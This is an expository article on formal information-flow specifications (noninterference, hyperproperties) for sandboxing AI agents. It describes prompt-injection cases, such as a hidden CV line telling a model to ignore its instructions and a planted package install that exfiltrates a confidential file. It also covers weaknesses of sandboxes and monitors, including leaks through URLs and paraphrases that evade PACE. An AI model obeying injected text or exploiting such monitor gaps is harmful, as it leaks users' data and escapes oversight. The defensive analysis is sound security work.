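# Hyperproperties and noninterference as specifications for AI agent sandboxing

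## AI agents, sandboxes and requirements that compare two runs

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. A sandbox is everything that limits what the agent can read, change or send. This includes checks on individual actions as well as operating-system isolation, although people often use the word only for the latter.

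Some limits on an agent apply to each run separately. If an agent deletes a protected file, the record of that run (its trace) is enough to prove that it broke a rule. Other limits, such as "what outsiders see must not depend on the secret", concern how several runs relate. Checking that limit requires knowing what the agent would have done if the secret had been different, which a trace of what it actually did doesn't show. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. The best-known one is noninterference, which forbids secret inputs from changing what an outsider sees or, in its other version, untrusted inputs from changing trusted results. Both ideas predate language-model agents, but they suit agents because an agent often reads private data and strangers' text in the same session and then acts with both in its context.

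### The agent loop

Most agents work in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes as a growing list of messages. An assistant with access to a calendar is one example of an agent.

1. The user asks for a meeting time next week. The program places this request after a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions.
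2. The program turns the whole conversation into one string of text and sends it to the model, together with a description of the available tools and their parameters.
3. The model returns either an ordinary reply or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments for it, usually in a format that the program can parse. The model executes nothing itself. The surrounding program makes the call, or refuses to.
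4. The program appends the result, here next week's calendar entries, to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary reply.

Everything in the conversation is input to every later query, so once the conversation includes the calendar entries, each later output is produced from text that contains them, whether or not they affected that output.

A single tool call can also have many effects. Many agents have a shell, a command line for running other programs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that one shell command can load scripts, launch programs and perform many file and network operations. Little of this may be apparent from the text of the command.

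### What a sandbox restricts and what a monitor sees

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, isolation limits which files a session can read, which it can write, and what it can reach on the network. The options range from a light wrapper around each shell command to a separate virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The light wrapper restricts only shell commands, and the agent's built-in file tools still run directly on the user's machine.

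Permissions determine whether an action runs, while isolation limits what it can access once it runs. OpenAI (2026) describes using both for its own coding agent, Codex. Codex may write in certain directories and contact certain internet domains. The network policy blocks some other domains, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and unfamiliar domains need approval from a person or a second AI model. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

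A more basic weakness of lists of permitted files and domains is that they ignore what the agent sends. Whoever runs a web server can see the addresses requested from it, so an agent that has read a confidential file can leak part of it by putting it in the address. A list can prevent this only by blocking the site, which also blocks harmless visits. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of this kind is either insecure or too restrictive, and Anthropic warns its users that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read.

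A runtime monitor is a finer-grained control, a trusted component that checks each action before it takes effect and may block it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that begins when the agent, in state *s*, proposes a tool call *t*. The monitor suspends execution, computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would lead to, and applies a policy Π to *s′*, which returns Allow or Block. If the call is allowed, it goes ahead. Otherwise the state stays at *s* and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else.

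Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how a script can block a tool call in Claude Code. Before the call, Claude Code passes the script the tool's name and input, for instance Bash and the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory. If the script returns a denial, Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the call still has to pass the normal permission checks.

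MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives the standard requirements for such a component: it must cover every access, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be possible to prove that it behaves correctly. The first condition is hard to meet with agents. A monitor that inspects only the text of shell commands misses the file and network operations those commands trigger, and a wrapper around the shell misses operations made through the agent's file tools.

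A monitor can keep a history, so its verdict on the tenth action may depend on the first nine. It can also use detailed records. OpenAI, for example, logs the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the tool results and the network requests that its proxy allowed or denied. But the history and these records describe only the run that is taking place, not the run that would have taken place with a different calendar.

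### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It arises because instructions and data reach the model in one string, and nothing in the architecture separates them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that web pages, emails and tool results deserve different degrees of trust but enter a single sequence of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and pass through the same layers of the network.

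*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The model may treat that line as a command, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

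Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the server runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text is added. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in the same family but explains that the same solution doesn't work for it. SQL, the standard database language, has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data, and natural language has no grammar of that kind. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally clean solution, which may never come. The two sources disagree mostly about the analogy, and both favour putting the protection outside the model, in ordinary software that constrains what the system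 can do.

Kim and colleagues describe an attack on an agent with a shell. A user asks the agent to find related research on the web and compare it with a confidential project. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install a software package for the comparison. The agent installs the package and runs it on the confidential design document, and the package sends the document to the attacker. A lax sandbox permits all of these steps. A strict sandbox blocks untrusted sites and confidential files, which stops the attack but also the comparison the user asked for. A better sandbox would let the agent read both kinds of source and restrict what it can do afterwards.

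David C relays a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. To apply the rule, the program has to track where each piece of text came from.

### Labels and how they combine

A label is a tag on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). The theory goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Most access controls of her time governed direct access to a file but not where its contents could go afterwards. Denning gave every object a security class and defined a relation between classes that specifies the permitted flows. Current papers write this relation as ⊑, so A ⊑ B means that information in class A may flow into class B.

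The simplest useful system has two classes: low (L) for data the observer may see, and high (H) for secrets. Information may flow from L to H, written L ⊑ H, but not from H to L. For example, a program may copy a list of public holidays into a secret file, but it may not copy the secret file into the list.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that both may flow into. For example, L ⊔ L = L and L ⊔ H = H, so a summary of one public and one secret document is secret. Denning argues that the result must be at least as restricted as each input. Suppose the rules let a program store the sum *a* + *b* in *c*, but not *a* by itself. The program could set *b* to zero and store the sum, and *a* would reach *c* anyway.

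Labels can have more than two values. Costa and colleagues use sets of permitted readers as labels, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a text derived from both.

Earlier work on military computers dealt with who may observe information, and MITRE extended it to integrity, which concerns who may modify information. With two classes, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the order is T ⊑ U. This means trusted data may flow into an untrusted document, where it does no harm, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted document. The join is T ⊔ U = U, so adding one untrusted paragraph makes the whole text untrusted.

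An agent needs labels for both trust and secrecy. Suppose it searches a company database, whose contents are trusted and secret, and then the public web, whose contents are untrusted and public. The label of the resulting conversation is the join of the two, untrusted and secret, which is the most restrictive of the four combinations. An email the model writes from that conversation might leak secrets to an outsider, and text that a stranger put on the web might have caused the model to write it.

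### Two runs of a calendar assistant

An agent can leak private information without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and notifies the people involved. The user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Anyone who reads the log of that run can find the leak, because the private details are in the email.

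*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of permission checks on agents, uses a less dramatic case. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues which of the user's slots are free but must not reveal why a slot is busy. The comparison is between two runs with the same request and the same free slots.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10:00 and 11:00 | 10:00 and 11:00 |
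| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10:00 | 11:00 |

Each message is harmless alone. In run B the assistant offers 11:00, the slot really is free, and the colleague may know that it is free. The message contains no word about an interview. Yet the only difference between the two situations is the reason for the busy slot, and the offer changed with it. A colleague who has learned the assistant's habits can read the offer of 11:00 as news of an interview. (This assumes that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same input. If it picks among free slots at random, two different offers prove nothing.)

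Even a complete log of run B cannot establish whether the assistant's proposal depended on the reason in the calendar entry. The log shows only that the assistant read the calendar, including the reason, and then proposed 11:00. An assistant that would propose 11:00 whatever the reason would produce the same log and leak nothing. To distinguish it from an assistant whose proposal depends on the reason, a tester has to change only the reason and check whether the proposal changes.

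By contrast, an auditor can check the rule "never email an outside address" from one log, because a single email to an outside address proves a violation, whatever the agent might have done in another run. A monitor can also enforce the rule by checking the recipient of each email before it goes out. Rules about order can work the same way. For example, Doshi and colleagues require that each change to an event be followed directly by one email to every attendee, which anyone can check from the sequence of calls.

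Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative rule of this easier sort that could replace the calendar requirement. It forbids the agent to send any email after it has listed the calendar's events. This keeps the reasons private, but most of the assistant's job is looking at the calendar, and once it has done so it could not offer 10:00 in run A or anything else.

Integrity requirements also compare two runs. Suppose a meeting invitation from a stranger contains a free-text note, and the user wants the note to have no effect on whom the assistant emails. The test uses two runs that are identical except for the note. If the recipients differ, the note influenced them when it should not have, whether or not it looks like an attack. A suspicious sentence in the note does not establish such influence, since the model may well have ignored it.

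The first question is how to write such a requirement precisely enough to separate what the assistant may reveal (which slots are free) from what it may not (why the others are busy). The second is what can enforce it, since a monitor watching the assistant offer 11:00 observes only that one run.

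## Trace properties, hyperproperties and noninterference

Noninterference dates from work on computers that several people share. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it roughly as follows: a group of users *G* does not interfere with a group *G′* if nothing *G* does affects what *G′* sees. A security policy is then a list of such statements, and verifying a system means proving that it satisfies every statement.

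Before noninterference, most models described security as rules about who may access what. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that access rules describe one mechanism, so they give no guidance where that mechanism falls short. It is also easy to build a system that obeys the letter of such rules but is obviously insecure. Noninterference doesn't specify a mechanism, and it covers leaks through an error message or a choice of meeting time as well as through a file.

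### Deleting the high user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a state machine. The function do(*s*, *u*, *c*) gives the next state when user *u* issues command *c* in state *s*, and out(*s*, *u*) gives what user *u* sees in state *s*. The machine is deterministic, so the same history of commands always produces the same output for a given user.

Let *w* be a history, meaning a sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it. Let view(*w*, *u*) be what *u* sees after *w*, and let purge(*w*, *G*) be what remains of *w* after deleting every command that a member of *G* issued. Then *G* does not interfere with *G′* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

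view(*w*, *u*) = view(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*).

Suppose Hana is a high user, whose activity is secret, and Leo is a low user. They issue five commands:

1. Hana creates a file called "merger".
2. Leo creates "menu".
3. Hana creates "budget".
4. Leo creates "rota".
5. Leo asks how many files there are.

Purging Hana's commands leaves commands 2, 4 and 5. If the machine counts every file, Leo sees a count of 4 after the full history and 2 after the purged one, so Hana interferes with Leo. If the machine counts only the files Leo may read, he sees a count of 2 both times.

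The definition covers all histories, so passing on this one proves little. In another history, Leo might try to create a file called "merger", and the error message "name already in use" would reveal that Hana's file exists. For a case like this, Goguen and Meseguer conclude that if creating, changing and deleting a file must not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist.

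The definition misses some leaks. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* lists its assumptions, including that the system is deterministic and that every secret enters as a high user's input. A machine that generates a cryptographic key from a low user's seed breaks the second assumption. Even with an added channel that sends the key to every low user, the machine would still satisfy noninterference, because there is no high command to delete. The calendar assistant has a similar problem. The confidential interview is already in the calendar when the run begins, so the purge has nothing to remove unless the model of the system treats the calendar entry as a high user's command.

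### Proving it one step at a time

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check them one by one. The usual way out is an unwinding theorem, which replaces the condition on whole histories with conditions on single actions. In Rushby's version, the verifier first chooses, for each user *u*, an equivalence relation ∼ᵤ on states, where *s* ∼ᵤ *t* means that *s* and *t* look the same to *u*. The verifier then proves three things:

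- **Output consistency:** if *s* ∼ᵤ *t*, any action by *u* returns the same output in *s* as in *t*.
- **Step consistency:** if *s* ∼ᵤ *t* and the same action happens in both, the two resulting states also look the same to *u*.
- **Local respect for the policy:** if someone who must not interfere with *u* acts in state *s*, the resulting state looks the same to *u* as *s* did.

These conditions are enough to prove noninterference, by induction on the length of the history. The proof compares two copies of the machine, the first running the full history and the second running the purged one. If the purge kept the next action, both copies perform it, and step consistency keeps their states alike for *u*. If the purge deleted the action, only the first copy performs it, and local respect keeps the states alike for *u*. At the end, output consistency gives *u* the same output from both copies.

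The conditions also help locate a leak. Suppose the machine numbers new files consecutively and Leo can see the numbers of his own files. A verifier might treat two states as the same to Leo when they contain the same low files. Step consistency then fails, because Leo's next file may be number 3 in one state and number 5 in the other. The verifier could add the counter to what Leo sees, but then local respect fails, because Hana advances the counter whenever she creates a file. No other relation will work either, because the machine does leak. Rushby proves that suitable relations exist for every secure system, although finding them may take ingenuity.

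Rushby mainly studies policies that the purge handles badly. In an encryption device, plaintext may influence the public network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. Deleting everything the plaintext side did would change what the network receives, so ordinary noninterference forbids even the encrypted traffic. The fix, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, deletes only actions that are not followed by an action from a permitted intermediary.

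### Sets of traces and sets of sets of traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) places noninterference in a general theory of requirements. In this theory, a trace is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops is treated as repeating its final state forever. A system is the non-empty set *T* of all traces it can produce.

A trace property is also a set of traces, the acceptable ones. A system *T* satisfies the trace property *P* if all its traces are acceptable, that is, if *T* ⊆ *P*. Clarkson and Schneider's example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file:

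NRW = { *t* | there are no *i* < *j* such that *t* reads a file at step *i* and writes to the network at step *j* }

The rule against sending any email after listing the calendar's events has the same form.

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each member is the complete set of traces of a system that the requirement permits, so a system with trace set *T* satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if *T* ∈ **H**. Hyperproperties can therefore express requirements that no single trace satisfies or violates on its own. For example, a performance requirement might limit the average response time over all of a system's runs to one second. A slow run is acceptable if enough fast runs offset it.

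Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. The systems that satisfy *P* are exactly the subsets of *P*, so the lift of *P* is its powerset, the set of all its subsets. If *P* contains just two traces, *a* and *b*, the permitted systems are {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}. (The powerset also contains the empty set, but a system must have at least one run.) So if a trace property permits two systems, it also permits the system that combines their runs. This tends not to hold for information-flow requirements.

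### Three versions of noninterference

To write noninterference as a hyperproperty, let highIn(*t*) be the sequence of high inputs in trace *t*, and low(*t*) the sequence of low inputs and outputs. Goguen and Meseguer's version then permits *T* if *T* is a deterministic state machine and

∀ *t* ∈ *T* ∃ *t′* ∈ *T*: highIn(*t′*) is empty ∧ low(*t′*) = low(*t*).

In words, for every run there is another with no high inputs that looks the same to the low observer.

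Many systems are not deterministic, or their designers leave some choices open. Generalized noninterference, which McCullough introduced for such systems, permits *T* if

∀ *t₁*, *t₂* ∈ *T* ∃ *t₃* ∈ *T*: highIn(*t₃*) = highIn(*t₁*) ∧ low(*t₃*) = low(*t₂*).

This means that any possible high inputs can occur together with anything the low observer might see. Whatever Leo observes, he can't rule out anything Hana might have done. Such requirements are called possibilistic because they concern which runs are possible and ignore how likely each one is. McLean showed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that they have a common structure. Given two runs of the system, the system must also have a third run that interleaves parts of both.

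Observational determinism takes a stricter line. Write *t₀* for the first state of *t*, *s* ∼ *s′* for states that look the same to the low observer, and *t* ≈ *t′* for traces that do. The requirement permits *T* if

∀ *t*, *t′* ∈ *T*: *t₀* ∼ *t′₀* ⟹ *t* ≈ *t′*.

Under observational determinism, if two runs start out looking the same to the low observer, they must go on looking the same. The system may make random choices internally, but they must not affect what the low observer sees. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, trace the idea to McLean and to Roscoe. It suits the calendar assistant better than the purge does, because the secret reason for the busy slot can be part of the initial state.

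Observational determinism is not a trace property. Suppose it were, and let *P* be the set of acceptable traces. A system with a single trace *t* satisfies observational determinism, since *t* looks the same as itself, so *t* must belong to *P*. The same goes for every other trace, so *P* contains all traces and every system satisfies observational determinism. But a system with two traces that start alike for the low observer and then visibly differ violates it, a contradiction.

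Runs A and B of the calendar assistant are such a pair. An assistant that can produce both runs fails, although one that could produce only run A or only run B would pass.

### When removing behaviour creates a leak

Engineers often start from a specification that leaves choices open and then settle them one at a time. Each step is a refinement, meaning that the new system's traces are a subset of the old one's. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if every trace of the old system is acceptable, so is every trace of the new one.

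Clarkson and Schneider give a small example in which refinement breaks secrecy. A system holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Secrecy requires that the set of possible outputs not depend on the secret. The system meets this requirement because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A refinement that always chooses the third option violates it, because its only possible output is the secret bit.

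| System | Possible runs (secret, output) | Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0, 1 or the secret | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | holds | fails |
| Always outputs the secret | (0, 0), (1, 1) | fails | fails |
| Always outputs 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | holds | holds |

Every run of the leaking system is also a run of the original. The system leaks because the refinement removed a run that generalized noninterference requires, one in which the secret is 0 and the output is 1.

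Anyone who replaces a component faces this problem. Suppose the calendar assistant's specification allows it to offer any free slot and has been proved secure in the possibilistic sense. A new version that offers only free slots conforms to the specification, but it still leaks if its choice depends on why another slot is busy, as in runs A and B. Checking that the new component never does anything the old one couldn't do is therefore not enough to show that it is secure.

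This can happen without anyone replacing anything. Zdancewic and Myers describe a program with three parallel threads that write to the same public variable. One writes *true*, one writes *false* and one writes a secret value. The final value may be true or false whatever the secret is, so the program looks secure in the possibilistic sense. But if the scheduler, which decides the order of the threads, tends to run the third one last, the public variable usually ends up holding the secret. They call exploiting such choices a refinement attack. Their remedy includes banning races, which means that whenever two threads access the same memory location and at least one of them writes to it, the program must fix the order.

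Observational determinism survives refinement because it is a condition on every pair of runs, and removing runs only leaves fewer pairs to compare. Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties that survive the removal of runs subset-closed, and show that these are exactly the hyperproperties for which refinement works as it does for trace properties. However, observational determinism also rejects harmless randomness. An assistant that chose between two free slots by tossing a coin would violate it, even though its offers would carry no information about the calendar. Neither version accounts for probabilities, and an agent that samples its output needs a definition that does.

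### What a finite amount of evidence can prove

A safety property is a trace property whose every violation happens within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later ones. The rule against network writes after file reads is a safety property because the record up to the forbidden write proves the violation, whatever the system does next.

Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea by replacing the single finite record with a finite set of them. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if, for every system that violates it, there is a finite set *M* of finite traces such that

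- every trace in *M* is the beginning of some run of the system, and
- every system that can produce all the beginnings in *M* violates the requirement too.

If *M* never has to contain more than *k* traces, the hyperproperty is *k*-safety. Ordinary safety properties correspond to 1-safety. Observational determinism is 2-safety, because two finite traces that start alike for the low observer and then visibly differ are enough to violate it, and no further runs can undo the violation.

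For some requirements, it can take more than two traces to show a violation. Suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and may output a share in any run. The requirement that it must not output all *k* shares across its runs is *k*-safety, since each run might reveal only one share, and showing a violation would then take *k* runs. If the requirement has to hold for every number of shares, it is still hypersafety, but it is not *k*-safety for any fixed *k*.

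Every hypersafety requirement is subset closed, so generalized noninterference can't be one. Clarkson and Schneider place it in the opposite class, hyperliveness. A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if any finite set of finite traces can be extended to a system that satisfies it. This is a serious drawback for testers, because no finite number of observations can refute generalized noninterference. A tester who has seen only the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the system with the secret bit may suspect that it always outputs the secret, but the runs (0, 1) and (1, 0) may exist and not have come up yet. Clarkson and Schneider prove that possibilistic information-flow requirements in general can't be refuted by finitely many observations either.

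Goguen and Meseguer's version, like generalized noninterference, requires that another run exist, but in a deterministic machine two finite traces can prove a violation. A tester can supply the same low inputs with and without the high ones and compare the low outputs. If the outputs differ, the machine violates the definition, because its inputs fix its outputs and it has no other run on those inputs that could make up for the difference. Clarkson and Schneider therefore classify this version as hypersafety when the only systems considered are deterministic state machines. It is not hypersafety over arbitrary systems, because a system may break the definition merely by being nondeterministic, and finitely many observations need not expose that.

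Whether a program stops can also leak information. One version of noninterference ignores this and compares only runs that finish. Its violations are pairs of finished runs with different low results, so it is hypersafety for programs that take an input and return a result. A stricter version also forbids a program to finish for one secret and run forever for another. This version is not hypersafety, because an unfinished run may still finish, so no finite record can establish that kind of leak. It is not hyperliveness either, because two finished runs with different low results violate it whatever happens later.

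The value of *k* matters in practice because Clarkson and Schneider also proved that checking a *k*-safety hyperproperty of a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of it running side by side, a technique known as self-composition. Two copies are enough for observational determinism. They had no comparably general method for hyperliveness or for hypersafety without a fixed *k*.

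### Noninterference as a formula

Clarkson and Schneider defined hyperproperties as sets, which are awkward to give to a program that checks them. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a language for writing hyperproperties that such a program can take as input. It builds on linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard notation for statements about a single run. In LTL, G *φ* means that *φ* holds at every step from now on. HyperLTL adds variables that stand for whole runs, with the quantifiers "for all runs" and "for some run".

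For a system with one low input and one low output, each either true or false, observational determinism becomes

`∀π. ∀π′. (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)`

Here `in_π` is the low input at the start of run π, and `out_π` is the low output of that run at the current step. The formula means that any two runs with the same low input at the start have the same low output at every step. High inputs don't appear in the formula, so they may differ between the two runs. For the calendar assistant, `in` would describe the free slots and `out` the offer, with a separate proposition for each slot.

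The formula for generalized noninterference needs a third run. Writing `high` for the high input and `low` for everything the low observer sees, it is

`∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G (high_π ↔ high_π″) ∧ G (low_π′ ↔ low_π″)`

The switch from "for all" to "for some" affects how hard a formula is to check. Clarkson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies any given HyperLTL formula, and that the amount of computation required depends on how often the quantifiers alternate. Formulas without alternation, such as the one for observational determinism, require the least, and the time to check them grows only polynomially with the number of states. Even so, the running time of their prototype checker grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they call the checker impractical for real-world programs.

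Later work has also checked hyperproperties while systems run. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*, generate monitors automatically from formulas in a related logic. But these monitors observe a fixed number of executions in parallel, whereas a monitor on an agent usually observes only one. Exhaustive checking in advance is no easier for an agent, because the number of possible conversations is enormous. Such checking is more realistic for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that decides which tool calls to allow.

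## Stating noninterference for an agent that samples its output

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program around it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The same request and calendar can therefore lead to different emails. A noninterference requirement for such an assistant has to compare probabilities, and whoever writes it must first decide which inputs may vary, who the observer is and what they see.

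### Choosing the inputs, the observer and the view

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement for an agent whose context has a slot for a secret. The content of the slot changes while the rest of the context, including the user's request and any text an attacker has planted, stays the same. For the calendar assistant, the slot would hold the reason for the busy time. For another agent, it might hold a confidential file, an entry in stored memory, or the system prompt if the developer wants to hide its wording from users. A single tool result, such as the calendar's, can mix secret and public data. If the whole result counted as secret, the assistant's offers could not depend on which times are free.

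Noninterference for integrity requires labeling each input by who could have written it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) trusts the system prompt and the user's request but not retrieved documents or tool outputs. Li and colleagues also distrust the descriptions of tools and of skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), because an attacker may have published them. The model reads these descriptions when it plans, much as it reads the developer's instructions, so a text's position in the prompt doesn't reliably indicate its label.

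The observer could be a colleague who receives an email, the operator of a website the agent visits, or someone who can read the logs. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lists places where a secret can appear: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs and outputs, shared memory, logs and stored files. In the paper's system, the observer is the part of the agent that runs the model. A trusted gateway keeps each sensitive value and gives the model only a reference ID and a short summary.

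Li and colleagues treat as visible an ordered list of everything that leaves the system, including the final answer, with each item's destination and exact bytes. A secret sent in code or in paraphrase therefore makes two runs differ, just as a verbatim copy would. An extra or missing message also changes the list, so a refusal can reveal a secret. But the list contains no clock times, so an assistant that took longer to reply on interview days could still pass. A timing requirement needs some tolerance because measurements are noisy. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (2018) allows running times to differ by up to a fixed ε.

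For the calendar assistant, the choices might look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the runs | Reason for the busy slot | Free-text note in a stranger's invitation |
| What stays the same | Instructions, request, tools, free slots | Instructions, request, tools, rest of the calendar |
| What the observer sees | Every message to the colleague, including refusals and silence | The addresses the assistant emails, in order |
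| What must be equal | The probability of each possible sequence of messages | The probability of each possible list of addresses |

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) covers both columns with one definition. Every value has a label that may include "secret", "untrusted" or both, and an observer at level *n* sees exactly the values whose labels may flow to *n*. The definition gives confidentiality when the observer may see untrusted data but not secrets, and integrity when the observer may see secrets but not untrusted data. In the calendar example, the text of an email may have the untrusted label and vary with the stranger's note, but the list of recipients may not.

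### Equal probabilities instead of equal possibilities

Suppose the assistant offers 10:00 with probability 0.99 when the busy slot hides an interview and with probability 0.01 otherwise. The rest of the time it offers 11:00. Both offers are possible in both cases, so the assistant satisfies generalized noninterference. But a colleague who knows its habits learns a lot from the offer. If they thought an interview 5% likely beforehand, an offer of 10:00 raises that to 84%:

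(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill (2018) consider possibilistic definitions too weak in practice, because one can easily construct examples that satisfy them and still reveal the secret. They draw on Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy, under which an observer should think a secret exactly as likely after the observation as before it.

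Probabilistic noninterference achieves this by requiring equal distributions. Let *c* be everything in the context except the secret, and let *v* be something the observer might see in a whole run. Then for every *c*, every *v* and every pair of secrets *s₀* and *s₁*,

P(*v* | *c*, *s₀*) = P(*v* | *c*, *s₁*).

An assistant that chooses between two free slots by tossing a fair coin now correctly passes. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduces a logic, comparable to HyperLTL, that can express the requirement as a formula. Garby and colleagues prove a version for their programming language that ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

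Exact equality is a lot to ask of a neural network, because almost any change to its input shifts the output probabilities a little. The approximate version therefore allows the two distributions to be up to δ apart. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

d(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(*v*) − Q(*v*)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if nothing the observer might see can occur under both. For the assistant it is

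½ (|0.99 − 0.01| + |0.01 − 0.99|) = 0.98.

The distance d also determines how well an observer can guess the secret. If the two secrets are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right with probability ½ + d/2, which is 0.99 here. *Combining Classical and Probabilistic Independence Reasoning* (2024) defines secrecy as allowing a guess to be right with probability at most ½ + ε. Blind guessing corresponds to ε = 0, and the assistant meets the definition only if ε is at least 0.49.

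Li and colleagues write the approximate requirement as a worst case. With view(*c*, *s*) for the distribution of what leaves the system,

sup_c sup_{s₀,s₁} d(view(*c*, *s₀*), view(*c*, *s₁*)) ≤ δ.

The symbol sup means the largest value over all possibilities (strictly, the least upper bound). A single context with a distance above δ violates the requirement, however rarely that context comes up.

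This limit applies to one run, but observers often see many. If the colleague asks about the same day again in a fresh session and gets a second offer of 10:00, their belief that the slot hides an interview rises from 84% to 99.8%. Weak leaks build up more slowly. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the distance would be 0.10, and the best guess of an observer who started from even odds would be right 55% of the time after one offer, 62% after nine, 84% after 101 and 96% after 301.

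Ma and Schmid prove a bound on this growth for the summaries their gateway releases. If each summary uses fresh randomness, the distance after many reads is at most the sum of the distances for the individual reads, capped at 1. For the weak leak above, the bound reaches 1 after ten offers, although the true distance is only about 0.24. The bound is more useful when δ is small. For example, a hundred runs at δ = 0.001 give a total distance of at most 0.1. A value of δ therefore means little unless the specification also limits how many runs the observer may see.

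### Why PACE does not claim noninterference

Li and colleagues describe probabilistic noninterference as the standard for judging their system, PACE, but they don't claim that PACE satisfies it. PACE runs two checks on each tool call just before the call runs. The first keeps a graph of recorded connections between data and calls, and searches it for a path from a secret or an untrusted text to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it cuts the path, usually by blocking the call. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised.

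Reviewing a tool in advance can't replace these checks. Li and colleagues describe a skill whose code always sends an email and whose written instructions tell the model what to put in it. A harmless version prescribes a fixed template, and a malicious version tells the model to copy in a password. The code is the same in both, so a reviewer who looks only at the code can't tell them apart. They prove that if such a reviewer must never exempt a leaking skill from runtime checks, the reviewer can't exempt the harmless one either. Verifying the code would be enough only if what the model passes to it didn't depend on the secret, which means the model itself would have to satisfy noninterference.

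The runtime checks fall short of noninterference for other reasons. PACE detects a secret that reappears verbatim or in certain standard encodings, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. It also can't detect files that a tool reads without declaring them, or external requests that a tool makes internally. Even a correct block can leak information, because an observer may notice the refusal. Li and colleagues therefore don't prove a bound on the distance for any value of δ.

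PACE stops most attacks in tests. The tests covered eight benchmarks and three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. In 79 comparisons with other defences, each for one kind of attack and one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark, the most successful kind of attack worked 48% to 100% of the time on undefended agents, depending on the model, and 0% to 8% of the time with PACE. An automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it.

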